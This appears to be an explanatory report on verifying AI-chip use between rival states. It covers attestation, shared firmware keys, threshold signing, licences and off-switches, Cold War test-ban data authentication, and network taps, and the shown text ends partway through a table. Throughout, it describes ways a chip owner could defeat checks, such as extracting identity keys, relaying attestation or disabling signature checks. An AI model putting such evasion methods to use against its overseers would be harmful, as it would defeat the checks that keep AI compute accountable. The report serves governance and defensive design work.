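# Verifying AI hardware that its owner controls: shared keys, external monitoring, inventory checks and destructive inspection

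## What is being verified, and why does the owner's control of the machine matter?

Verification of AI hardware means checking, from outside, whether a party uses its AI chips as it says it does. AI chips are processors built to train or run AI models in data centres, such as high-end graphics processors (GPUs). The owner holds and operates the chips and makes the claims; technical papers call it the prover. The verifier checks those claims, and may be a rival state, an international body, a regulator or an auditor. Most verification methods are still proposals or prototypes. The owner's control of the machines is a problem for all these methods because much of the evidence comes from machines in the owner's building, and the owner has a reason to falsify it.

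Interest in chips comes from attempts to regulate AI through computing power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for this approach: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and operations can be counted. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on numbers), and the United States required developers to report large training runs from 2023 until a later order withdrew the rule in January 2025. In both cases, developers supplied the figures themselves. Ansari found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had set up an independent technical means of checking such figures. A regulator may be able to accept this from a domestic company, which it can take to court, but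 a state that is asked to hold back its own AI programme on a rival's word does not have that recourse.

### The claims to be checked

Suppose two rival states have tested an AI model and cleared it for civilian use, and have agreed that neither may train a more powerful one without tests. One state declares a data centre of 50,000 AI chips and says they run the cleared model. The other must decide whether to believe the declaration.

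*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet gone through peer review, divides this decision into the claim that the declared uses are as stated and comply with the rules, and the claim that there are no undeclared uses. Each claim can fail in two ways. The owner might lie about a declared job, using the chips to train a new model while the records show them answering customers' questions. It might also report the job truthfully and hope that nobody notices a fault, such as a missing safety test. The owner might hide an undeclared job by running it on some of the chips while the rest run the declared job, or by running it in a second, undeclared data centre.

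If an owner has 50,000 chips, a check with a five per cent margin of error could miss a large-scale violation. Over a 30-day month, those chips provide 36 million chip-hours. The owner could take four per cent of that, or 1.44 million chip-hours, by diverting 2,000 chips for the whole month or all 50,000 for just under 29 hours. Baker and colleagues call a use of AI chips "large-scale" when it takes thousands of high-end chips over several months, so a four per cent diversion would count if it continued from month to month. The owner could also split the violation, with 1,000 chips hidden inside the declared site and 1,000 elsewhere, so that neither part looks large. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each separate check at, say, half the threshold that the agreement as a whole is meant to enforce.

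They also point out that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. If the checks would catch 95% of violations along three of the routes and 20% along the fourth, an owner who wants to cheat will take the fourth, so the real chance of detection is close to 20%. A very good method for confirming declared work therefore adds little if nobody looks for undeclared chips. This reasoning ignores what each route costs the owner, which may matter a good deal, since a second data centre is expensive.

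### Keys, signatures and secure boot

The most direct evidence about a chip's work would come from the chip itself, because it handles the code and the data. An outside observer has to infer the work from cables, power meters or people. However, the owner could alter whatever the chip reports, and the standard remedy is a digital signature.

A signature scheme uses a pair of keys, which are two very large, mathematically related numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The signer computes a signature from the message and the private key, and anyone can then check it using the message and the public key. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed, and nobody without the private key can in practice produce a signature that passes. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this message, but not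 that the message is true or that the key is still where it should be.

Firmware is low-level software stored in a device that governs how the device starts and behaves. A chip with secure boot starts only with firmware that carries a valid signature from an approved key. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a white paper from the chip designer NVIDIA, describes secure boot on the H100, a widely used AI chip. Circuits on the chip check that NVIDIA has signed the firmware, and other hardware blocks any change to the firmware between loading and the next reset.

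Firmware is useful to a verifier because it constrains everything that runs afterwards. If the only firmware a chip will accept keeps a signed log of every job, the owner cannot secretly leave a job out. But this gives whoever holds the signing key, normally the vendor, a lot of power. Baker and colleagues think the authority to approve firmware could perhaps pass to a chosen verifier, though owners would be unlikely to welcome that. Under other proposals, several parties would sign together (quorum signing).

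The other relevant feature, confidential computing, runs a program in a protected part of the processor and encrypts the data that go in and out. Its designers intended it for cloud customers who want to process private data on somebody else's machine. It could also help two rivals. The owner would supply its secret model, the verifier would supply its tests, both would read the testing program beforehand, and only a short result such as "pass" would leave the protected area. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the feature for three generations of its GPUs, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin.

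### Attestation, step by step

Attestation joins these pieces together. It is a signed report by a device about its own identity and the software it is running. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe it in terms that fit any vendor, in an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops internet protocols. Nertney gives the details for the H100. Stripped of the networking, the exchange goes like this:

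1. The checking side draws a fresh random number *n*, of at least 128 bits in NVIDIA's system, and sends it to the chip. Without *n*, the owner could record a good report today and send it again next month, after changing the software.
2. The chip measures its software. A measurement *m* is typically a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. Measurement goes in layers: code in read-only memory measures the program that loads next before starting it, and that program measures the one after. No layer may alter the record of itself.
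3. The chip puts *n* and *m* into a report and signs the report with an attestation key. A second key, unique to the chip and burned into it at the factory, vouches for the attestation key, and a chain of certificates (signed statements about whose key is whose) leads from there up to NVIDIA.
4. The checking side confirms the signature, follows the certificates up to NVIDIA, makes sure that nobody has revoked any of them, and confirms that the report contains the *n* it sent.
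5. It compares *m* with a reference value *m\**, the fingerprint that approved software of that version ought to give. If the two agree, the chip passes; if they differ, a written policy decides whether the difference is a known and harmless one.

An online service run by NVIDIA normally carries out the last two steps. NVIDIA also plans for local checking at sites with no outside connection, and warns that a local copy of the revoked-certificate list may be out of date. A state checking a rival would presumably want to carry out these steps itself.

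A pass shows only that a genuine chip ran a known version of NVIDIA's firmware, in a known configuration, at the time of the check. The user's programs start afterwards, so the report doesn't show whether the chip then serves a cleared model or trains a forbidden one. To close that gap, Baker and colleagues propose "workload certificates", signed records of which code and data produced which model or output. Developers have already released a limited version. A complete version would need secure boot that the owner cannot turn off. It would also need a way to recognise model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and data that the owner has disguised, which remains an open problem.

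Even the narrower conclusion rests on assumptions, and the mathematics of signatures supports none of them.

Checking a chip against the reference value assumes that the designer is honest. If the approved firmware contains a hidden function, *m* still equals *m\** and the chip passes. Layered measurement cannot check the first layer, because there is nothing beneath it to measure it. Birkholz and colleagues leave claims about that layer to an "endorser", in practice the company that made the device. Outside experts can reduce this dependence by studying the design, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a paper at the 2026 MLSys conference, describes NVIDIA's confidential computing as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Between rivals, whether to trust the designer is a political question. A Chinese inspector at an American site would have to trust an American company's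 reference values, and an American inspector at a Chinese site would face the same problem with chips from Huawei, which has also worked on confidential computing.

Someone at the factory could change the circuits so that the chip measures one program and runs another (a hardware Trojan). The factory also handles the identity keys. Nertney writes that NVIDIA destroys all other copies of each chip's private key during manufacture, leaving the key only in that chip's fuses. That may well be true, but a verifier cannot confirm it by examining the chip. Anyone who had kept a copy of the key could sign reports as that chip, whatever the chip was doing.

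The signature is reliable only if the private key stays inside the chip. An owner who extracts the key can use ordinary software to produce a correct-looking report with the right *n* and the approved *m*, whatever the chip is doing. Each H100 has its own identity key, so extracting one key compromises one chip's identity rather than the whole fleet's. This limits the damage but also makes the extraction harder to detect.

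The verifier also has to know which machine replied. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that use attestation to prove that a client has reached a genuine protected server. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection, and none prevented a relay, in which the client checks a legitimate server but sends its data to a different one. The evidence covers the software's integrity but not the server's location. In the running case, 50,000 valid reports would show that 50,000 valid identities exist somewhere, but not that the chips in the hall produced the reports.

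### An owner with a laboratory

Most computer security defends against attackers who reach a machine over a network. They can send it data and look for mistakes in its software. The defender can patch the mistake, cut the connection, or notice the intrusion and call for help.

The owner of a data centre is a different kind of adversary. It can open the machines and study them for years. It can ruin chips for practice, since fifty chips at about $30,000 each would cost $1.5 million and make up 0.1% of the stock. It also controls the building, the staff, the electricity and the network, so an alarm would alert its own staff first. If the owner is a state, it may also be able to call on professional chip designers.

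*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report from a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, concludes that protective features need to hold against well-resourced physical attackers, potentially including states. Vendors do not design for such attackers. NVIDIA's 2023 white paper lists "basic physical attacks" among the threats that its confidential computing addresses and "sophisticated physical attacks" among those it does not. The 2025 edition, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), makes the same distinction. "Basic" attacks here are those that use equipment to listen in on the connections between components. Leaving out sophisticated attacks is reasonable for a product sold to cloud companies, whose business would suffer if customers caught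 them attacking their own machines, but an owner under an arms-control agreement has different incentives.

Published tests suggest that little separates basic attacks from sophisticated ones. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reported the latest test in September 2026. Researchers who controlled a server's software and had brief physical access to the server defeated the protections on Intel server processors, even forging attestation, and weakened those on AMD's to a lesser degree. Both companies replied that they do not design against attacks that need physical access. The test was on central processors (CPUs), not AI chips, but it still matters for AI chips because NVIDIA's feature works only with a CPU that has Intel's or AMD's form of confidential computing, as Nertney and Mandakolathur explain.

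The way the feature is set up also reflects its commercial purpose. On the H100, the operator controls the server management software that switches confidential computing on and off. A customer can refuse to send data to a machine in the wrong mode, but a verifier has no data to withhold, so an agreement would have to treat a missing report as a violation in itself. Ansari notes that a regulator might adapt the H100's counters of operations and data traffic to measure a chip's work. He rates this approach the weakest against a hostile owner, because the counters were designed for debugging and can be accessed through firmware interfaces. Nertney adds that full confidential mode disables performance counters, which a verifier might want to read, because they could leak information about the customer's work.

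A device can still be useful without being unbreakable. Ansari distinguishes commercial firms, non-state groups and nation states as adversaries, and argues for the standard that international nuclear inspectors apply, under which interference should leave traces that an inspector can find. Baker and colleagues ask for the same minimum in secure boot, with random inspections to look for the traces. This is much more attainable than keeping a state out of its own machines forever, but it depends on inspections being carried out.

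### The record of built-in security features

After reviewing the literature and interviewing 18 experts, Baker and colleagues doubted that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips would prove robust. They call the track record "mixed at best". Individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly got past the protections of leading companies. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high-level certification. Apple, SpaceX and NVIDIA have all had failures in secure boot. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related start-up protections.

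These numbers need careful reading, because a long list of discovered flaws partly reflects how much people have looked for them. Vendors can also repair some flaws in firmware, and security has improved in places. Public methods for defeating secure boot on iPhones were common in the early and middle 2010s, but now work only on phones whose software is years out of date. Much of the record also concerns phones and general-purpose processors, not AI chips in data centres. But none of this helps a verifier much, because an owner needs only one flaw and has no reason to publish it.

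The other current problem is the companies' security practices. Academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware firms rarely engage the leading security laboratories to attack their products before release. When the paper appeared, NVIDIA had no programme for paying outsiders who report flaws. Several interviewees wanted AI chips to include a separate region used only for security, because a small, simple part is easier to defend. NVIDIA's GPUs instead give the task to a processor with broader duties. However, one of the interviewees said that researchers had broken such dedicated modules whenever they obtained one. The recommendation probably still stands, but as a way to make attacks harder rather than impossible.

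Baker and colleagues regard the remaining four challenges as inherent in AI chips. First, security features slow chips down and delay releases, while customers pay for speed. Second, the verifier may distrust the designer and the factory. Third, the owner controls the machine's surroundings. Fourth, hardware is hard to correct after it has shipped. They estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. At the same price per chip, replacing the 50,000 chips in the running case would cost $1.5 billion. Vendors also drop features for their own reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will discontinue SGX, one of its two confidential-computing technologies, five years after bringing it to mainstream servers, and will concentrate on the other. Both have had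 numerous vulnerabilities, although Intel does not give security as the reason. An arms-control agreement that relied on such a feature would depend on the vendor's product plans.

Baker and colleagues think that built-in features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, and that the existing ones may turn out to be secure enough. However, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that those most needed to verify a treaty were also the least mature. For chips that count their own operations in a way an owner cannot falsify, he cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. The 50,000 chips already in the hall would still lack this feature.

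This is the case for separating the equipment that does the checking from the equipment being checked. Proposals to do this address four weak points in the arrangement described so far. The first is who holds the keys, since whoever can sign firmware decides what the chip will report. The second is who takes the measurements, since a chip's reports about itself pass through hardware the owner controls, while readings from an external cable tap or power meter don't have to. The third is whether each device is what it is supposed to be. This applies to the verifier's instruments as much as to the owner's chips, and checking it requires seals, enclosures and sometimes taking devices apart. The fourth is whether every device is counted, since checks on the 50,000 declared chips provide no information about chips the owner didn't declare.

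## How can rival parties share control of the keys?

Rival parties can share control of a key by arranging that neither can use it alone. But an AI chip depends on several keys, and sharing makes sense for only some of them.

### What each key allows its holder to do

The identity key, which authenticates a chip's attestation reports, belongs only inside the chip. A thief could use it to forge that chip's reports but not to change what the chip does. O'Gara and colleagues describe how an owner could load a stolen key onto a second chip in another place, which would then answer location checks as if it were the first. Sharing this key would be a mistake because every additional holder could forge reports.

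The vendor holds the firmware-signing key today. According to NVIDIA documentation cited in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024), secure boot on the H100 also rejects outdated firmware (rollback protection) and can revoke keys. Whoever holds the signing key can approve firmware that leaves jobs out of a log, or do harm by withholding a signature, for example from a fix for a known flaw. Even without stealing the key, an employee of the manufacturer could slip a hidden function into official firmware, as Petrie points out.

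A licence key would sign licences to operate, messages that permit a chip to do a set amount of work. Intel On Demand, a commercial precedent, sells customers licences that unlock functions of chips they already own. Proposals for AI chips would give the key to a regulator or a group of states. The key's holder could let a favoured owner run chips without limit, or stop an owner's chips by letting their licences run out.

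Control of the firmware key outranks control of the licence key. In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip verifies licences using the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. Anyone who can sign firmware can therefore replace the regulator's key with their own. If five states shared the licence key while the vendor kept the firmware key, the vendor could still issue licences without the states' agreement.

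### Counting signatures

The simplest way to share control of firmware is to give each party its own key and require several signatures. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report commissioned by the British government research funder ARIA, proposes fitting AI chips with a "guarantee processor". This small security processor, which has an open design, checks the chip's work against agreed rules. The rules will need to change as AI does, so the processor must accept updates, but only those that at least k of n named parties have approved.

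Suppose that the two rivals in the running case and three neutral states each hold a key, and that any three of the five can approve an update (k = 3, n = 5). Petrie and Aarne give the check as a short program:

1. The processor computes a hash of the proposed firmware file.
2. It goes through the signatures that came with the file. Each carries the name of a signer, and the processor ignores any signer who is not on its stored list.
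3. It ignores a signer whose valid signature it has already counted. Otherwise one state could approve an update alone by signing three times.
4. It tests the signature against the hash, using the public key that its list gives for that signer. If the signature passes, the signer joins the tally.
5. When the tally reaches three, the processor accepts the update. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the update.

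All three signers must therefore have signed the same file, but the check does not show that they understood it. A careful state would read the source code, compile the firmware itself, and sign only if its own copy had the same hash.

An update can also change the list of signers and the value of k. Petrie and Aarne allow this so that the parties can admit a new member or replace a stolen key. But three of the five states could also approve an update that removes the other two, so a state that joined because it was promised one vote in five would have no guarantee of keeping it. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different updates, with a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within an agreed range. The same idea could protect membership, by requiring every member to sign any change to the list.

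No single party must be able to change the program that counts signatures. If the vendor alone can sign that program, it can replace it with one that accepts only the vendor's signature. The original list of public keys matters just as much. The companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), proposes putting the states' keys into the processor during assembly, so the parties would need some way to confirm which keys the assembler put there.

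### Who can approve and who can block

If k of n holders must sign an update, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to block it, because only k − 1 possible signers remain. Aarne and Petrie give the blocking number as n − k, which is one too low because the remaining k holders can still approve the update. A thief must steal k keys to approve an update, and the group can lose up to n − k keys and still approve one.

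| Rule | Keys needed to approve, or to forge approval | Refusals needed to block | Keys the group can lose and still approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Under a 3-of-5 rule, the three neutral states could impose firmware on both rivals. Under a 4-of-5 rule, they would need at least one rival's agreement, but either rival could still be outvoted by the other four. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to find this unacceptable, since a majority could write rules that slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore prefer a small group of major states or blocs, all of which must sign. Smaller states could act together as one member.

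Under a unanimity rule, agreement takes longer with more members, and the group can adopt a new restriction only when its most risk-tolerant member accepts it. Losing a single key also ends all updates. Weighted votes can reduce these problems slightly. Suppose each rival has two votes, each of the three neutral states has one, and an update needs six of the seven. Either rival can then block an update alone, as can any two neutral states together, but updates can continue if one neutral state's key is lost. Losing a rival's key would still end updates, as it would under any rule that gives that rival a veto.

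### Splitting one key

A group can also divide a single key among its members. Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently published methods for this in 1979, and Shamir's needs only school algebra. Take the number 7 as the secret and do all arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Choose a random slope, say 3, and draw the line 7 + 3x. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, and each party receives the height at a different point:

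- Party 1 gets 7 + 3 = 10.
- Party 2 gets 7 + 6 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11.
- Party 3 gets 7 + 9 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11.

Any two parties can recover the secret, because two points fix a line. Parties 1 and 2 subtract their shares to find the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from party 1's share to get the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Party 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because its share of 10 fits a secret of 0 with slope 10, a secret of 1 with slope 9, and so on through all eleven possibilities. Requiring three shares takes a curve with an x² term, and requiring k shares takes a polynomial of degree k − 1. Real keys are numbers of nearly 80 digits or more, which is too large to guess.

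This protects a key in storage. But to sign anything, the parties must reassemble the key on some machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy the key and sign alone from then on. Rivals who need to sign every few months would run this risk each time.

With threshold signing, the parties produce a signature from their shares without ever reassembling the key. This works with certain signature schemes because they use the key only in simple sums and products. In the toy example, the secret equals twice party 1's share minus party 2's share: 20 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. Suppose a signature requires the secret multiplied by 5, a number derived from the message. Party 1 multiplies its own share by 5 and gets 50, or 6 modulo 11. Party 2 does the same and gets 10. Combining these results as before gives 12 − 10 = 2, without anyone needing to know the secret. Multiplying the secret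 directly gives the same answer, since 5 × 7 = 35, which is 2 modulo 11.

In this toy version, anyone who saw party 1's result could divide it by 5 to find party 1's share. In real schemes, each party hides its share by adding fresh random numbers to its contribution. These methods are well established. The Internet Research Task Force, which studies long-term questions about the internet, published a specification of one of them, FROST, in 2024.

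A chip cannot distinguish a threshold signature from an ordinary one, so threshold signing could work with the 50,000 chips already in the hall, which check for one signature from one key, provided their signature scheme is suitable. Separate signatures need a chip that can count them, but they record who approved each update, which a threshold signature does not. They also make membership easier to change, because the group only has to edit a list. Under threshold signing, the remaining members must make new shares and trust that enough former members have deleted their old ones, which still work if the public key stays the same. For a new chip designed with a treaty in mind, separate signatures look like the better choice.

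### Making keys, cancelling them and losing them

In the toy example, whoever chose the 7 and handed out the shares knows the secret. Joint key generation removes the need for such a person. Suppose the owner's state privately picks the line 4 + x and the verifier's state privately picks 3 + 2x, which add up to 7 + 3x. The verifier's state shares its value at x = 1, which is 5, and the owner's state adds its own 5 to get 10. The owner's state shares its value at x = 2, which is 6, and the verifier's state adds its own 7 to get 13, or 2 modulo 11. They now hold the same shares as parties 1 and 2 above, and neither has seen the 7. A real protocol also lets each side test that the other's points are consistent, and makes both commit to their choices in advance so that neither can steer the result.

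Splitting an existing key does not provide this protection. NVIDIA could divide its current firmware-signing key among five states, but none of them could confirm that NVIDIA had deleted the original, because copying a key leaves no trace. The parties would need to generate a new key together and make the chips stop accepting the old one. Petrie found little public documentation of AI chips' security features, so it is unclear whether the chips now in service would allow this. Requiring a separate signature from each state reduces the problem, because each state can generate its own key at home and share only the public half. Separate signatures do not protect against copies of the chips' identity keys that someone may have kept at the factory.

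If a thief steals one signer's key, the other signers can approve an update that removes it from the list. The update protects only the chips that install it, and an owner who would benefit from the old list can refuse to install it, or can install it and later try to go back to the old version. Rollback protection guards against going back with a counter that can only rise. The chip rejects any firmware with a version number below the counter. Petrie recommends that attestation reports include the counter's value, because a single flawed release could otherwise remain usable indefinitely on chips whose counters never moved past it. The signers also need to remove stolen keys quickly, because a thief who gathers k keys can use the same procedure to remove the rightful signers.

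The opposite danger is losing too many keys. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, considers an attacker who destroys every copy of the keys that issue licences, which would permanently disable the chips. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using hardware security modules, devices that store keys and sign with them without releasing them. But every backup is another target for thieves. Secret splitting is useful here within a single government. If any two of three ministries can rebuild the state's key, the state keeps its vote even if a fire destroys one ministry's share, and no rival needs to be involved.

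Shared control of an important key has worked in practice. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, protects the system's top signing key by requiring at least three of seven appointed outsiders to be present before anyone can use it. But these outsiders are not rivals, and ICANN supplies the building and the equipment.

### Simmons and the monitoring of nuclear tests

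Rival states faced much of this problem during the Cold War. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, so a state that promises not to test can let its rival place seismic instruments on its territory. At Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, the mathematician Gustavus Simmons worked on how each side could trust the data. WordDisk's *Gustavus Simmons* lists the cryptography of verifying the nuclear test ban among his main concerns there.

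The monitoring state fears that the host will alter the readings. The host fears that the instrument will send out more than seismic data, and that the monitor will invent a reading to accuse it. Encrypting the data would satisfy the monitor but not the host, which could no longer read what was leaving the country. The data can instead stay readable and carry an authenticator, a short code computed from the data and a secret key. If only the monitor holds that key, the host cannot change a reading without being caught. But the monitor can then fabricate a reading, and a third country cannot tell whether the monitor or the host is lying.

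*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) solves this by linking two or more private authentication channels in a chain. Each party contributes one part and needs to trust only that part. Everyone can read all the data at any time. No group smaller than the full set of parties can forge a reading undetected, and no party can undermine the others' confidence by acting alone, for example by publishing its own key. A neutral arbiter can also verify that a reading is genuine. This is an n-of-n quorum rule for evidence. After nearly two decades of work, Simmons called it a complete technical solution.

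Simmons's solution was complete for the problem he set himself, which assumed that a sound instrument already existed and that cheating could occur only in the handling of its data. Real monitoring systems must also protect the instruments themselves. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes the network that watches for nuclear tests. Its stations keep their equipment in locked vaults, cabinets or buildings fitted with intrusion switches. Analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background readings and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. Many seismometers detect the same explosion, so false data from one of them stands out. No distant instrument records what an AI chip is calculating, so a verifier has far less to compare the chip's log against.

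Simmons also discovered that an authenticator can carry a hidden message, which he called a subliminal channel. If the same reading has many valid authenticators, whoever builds the device can make it choose ones that encode extra information. He found this flaw in a scheme for counting American missiles that moved among a larger number of silos, where a few secret bits could have revealed which silos were occupied. According to ScienceBlogs (2018), the scheme was never used, and Simmons attributed this to its cost rather than to the flaw. An owner of AI chips has the same reason to worry about any signing device that the verifier supplies, since its signatures could leak confidential data. Schemes that allow exactly one valid signature per message prevent this kind of leak.

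### Licences and off-switches

So far the keys have controlled what a chip will report, but they can also control whether it runs at all. The parties need this power to impose a new rule on an unwilling owner, who could otherwise ignore the update. Petrie and Aarne note that voluntary updates are enough when the system only has to give evidence, because each report identifies the set of rules it refers to. To force an update, they would make chips depend on expiring licences that specify a minimum firmware version.

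In Petrie's 2024 design, a licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The paper's example grants 10^15 cycles, which last about a week on a chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles per second. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence that names it, has a valid signature and carries a higher serial number than any it has used before. It records the serial number, adds the cycles to its allowance and counts down as it works. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can bring licences in by any route.

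The chip loses any unused allowance when it is switched off. Its protected memory may have room to record only tens or hundreds of used licences, which favours larger and less frequent ones. An owner could also stockpile licences to keep going after the regulator stops issuing them, so Petrie suggests that the regulator ask for evidence that earlier licences have been used before granting more. Shorter licences give the regulator quicker control, but they also create more work for the owner and make failed deliveries more damaging.

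This design relies on a single firmware check, so an owner who defeats that check has an unrestricted chip. Petrie's off-switch paper proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" through the circuits of a new chip to try to remove this single point of failure. Each block would control an operation the chip needs, such as addition or data routing. Every block generates its own random 128-bit number and stops working unless it receives a licence signed for that number, which prevents anyone from using a licence twice. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

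The blocks in the main version store no secrets, only the issuer's public key, so an attacker who reads them gains nothing. The key is fixed in the circuit, so nobody who controls the firmware can replace it, but the issuer cannot replace it either if the private key is stolen. Petrie therefore proposes requiring a quorum to use the private keys, and using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft. His design is mainly meant to resist a secret non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion. Resisting a state that openly attacks its own chips is a more ambitious aim.

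### Objections to remote disabling

An off-switch gives its holder power over the owner's economy and perhaps over its armed forces. The holder can stop the chips by letting their licences expire. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could abuse this power even when several states share the keys. Suppose every member must sign each update and every update expires after three months. Any member could then threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If it has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, it could carry out the threat and gain from it.

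Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller group extend the life of the current firmware when negotiations fail. But if one signature is enough for an extension, a state could agree to a strict new rule and secretly extend the old firmware for some of its own data centres. If an extension takes a majority of three members, two can act together against the third. They propose that each member's signing device could number everything it signs, so that a second, conflicting approval would be impossible. They leave the details to further research.

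Remote disabling has already drawn public objections. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The agency cited American calls for tracking features and claims about remote shutdown. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. In a company statement that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should not contain kill switches, because customers could not remove them and hackers or hostile states could exploit them.

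These are separate complaints. China's is about who controls the switch, and sharing the keys is a reasonable answer to it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running. Under this 1-of-n rule, a chip would stop only if all n states refused to license it. But any state in the group could license its own chips, so the rule could restrain outsiders but not members, and two rivals who both held keys could not use it to restrain each other.

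Sharing the keys does not answer Reber's complaint, because a flaw in the switch is dangerous whoever holds them. Petrie accepts that faulty security blocks could stop legitimate work, though he thinks ordinary chip-design methods can manage the risk. A minimum level of function that no update can remove would limit the harm. Aarne and Petrie's version would always allow small clusters to run anything, and might permanently allow certain approved jobs, such as answering users' questions with a model that has passed its tests. They consider this very hard to build into early versions. They add that a high minimum weakens the agreement, that too low a minimum protects nobody, and that a security flaw in the permanent part could not be repaired without the owner's cooperation.

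Baker and colleagues propose a way for the verifier to keep the information that licences provide while giving up the power to disable chips. The owner would issue its own licences, using a small number of designated chips known to the verifier, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips. In the running case, the verifier would expect requests from 50,000 chips. If requests came from 52,000, it would know about the extra 2,000 but could not switch any of them off. The owner would still be vulnerable to sabotage of the issuing chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping spares in highly secure places. The method would miss hidden chips that can run without licences, such as older models and chips whose licence check the owner had defeated.

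There is also a strategic argument for leaving out the switch. Aarne and Petrie compare a state's gain from breaking an agreement with its gain from keeping it, which they set at 1. Let W be the value of winning an AI race, d the probability that an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe, and p the probability that the first state to break the agreement goes on to win. Losing counts as zero, like a catastrophe. Keeping the agreement is the better choice if

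W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the agreement holds as long as p is below 0.74. With W = 2, the limit falls to 0.56. These inputs are guesses, and a model of two states with two choices each leaves out a great deal. The comparison is still useful because a switch affects p. Under an agreement that only verifies, a state that catches its rival cheating can respond at once. If locks restrict its own chips, it must first find a way to break them while the cheater builds a lead. Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements based on verification alone would probably be more stable, except where a short violation could do decisive damage before anyone reacted.

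### What exists and what could defeat it

Most of the techniques needed are in use somewhere. Vendors sign firmware, chips refuse unsigned firmware, companies sell licences that unlock processors, and cryptographers have worked out how to split keys and sign jointly. None of the proposals discussed here reports a chip that combines these techniques under the control of rival states. Petrie and Aarne's quorum check is a page of pseudocode. The off-switch has no prototype and would take years to reach the market. In 2024 Petrie roughly estimated, without access to the chips' internal designs, that a firmware-only proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six.

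Shared custody protects the parties from each other's misuse of the signing keys, but an owner who defeats the chip's security can cheat even if all those keys stay safe. If the owner can read a chip's identity key, it can sign false reports about firmware that all five states approved. If it can make the chip skip the signature check, it can run firmware that none of the states has seen, whether the rule is 3-of-5 or 5-of-5.

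## What can taps on the data cables reveal?

A network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing over a cable between machines. It gives the verifier a record that does not come from the chip, so an owner who has extracted a chip's identity key cannot use the key to falsify that record. The cables are outside the chips, so engineers can add taps to data centres already in use. Baker and colleagues count taps among six largely independent ways to verify an agreement on AI, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware beside the chips.

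### Where a tap can sit

AI chips exchange data with their own memory, with other chips in the same rack, with other servers, with storage and with the outside world. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya compares most of these links for a group of 256 chips in 32 servers. The 50,000 chips in the running case would form about 195 such groups. The costs in the table are his estimates, as a share of the whole data centre's cost.

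| Link | Data rate | What the data show | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip to its memory | About 3 TB/s per H100 | Everything the chip reads from or writes to memory | Requires a redesigned chip |
| Chip to chip within a rack | About 1.8 TB/s per chip in a rack of 72 | Pieces of a calculation that several chips share | Requires the hardware maker's help and at least a year before manufacture |
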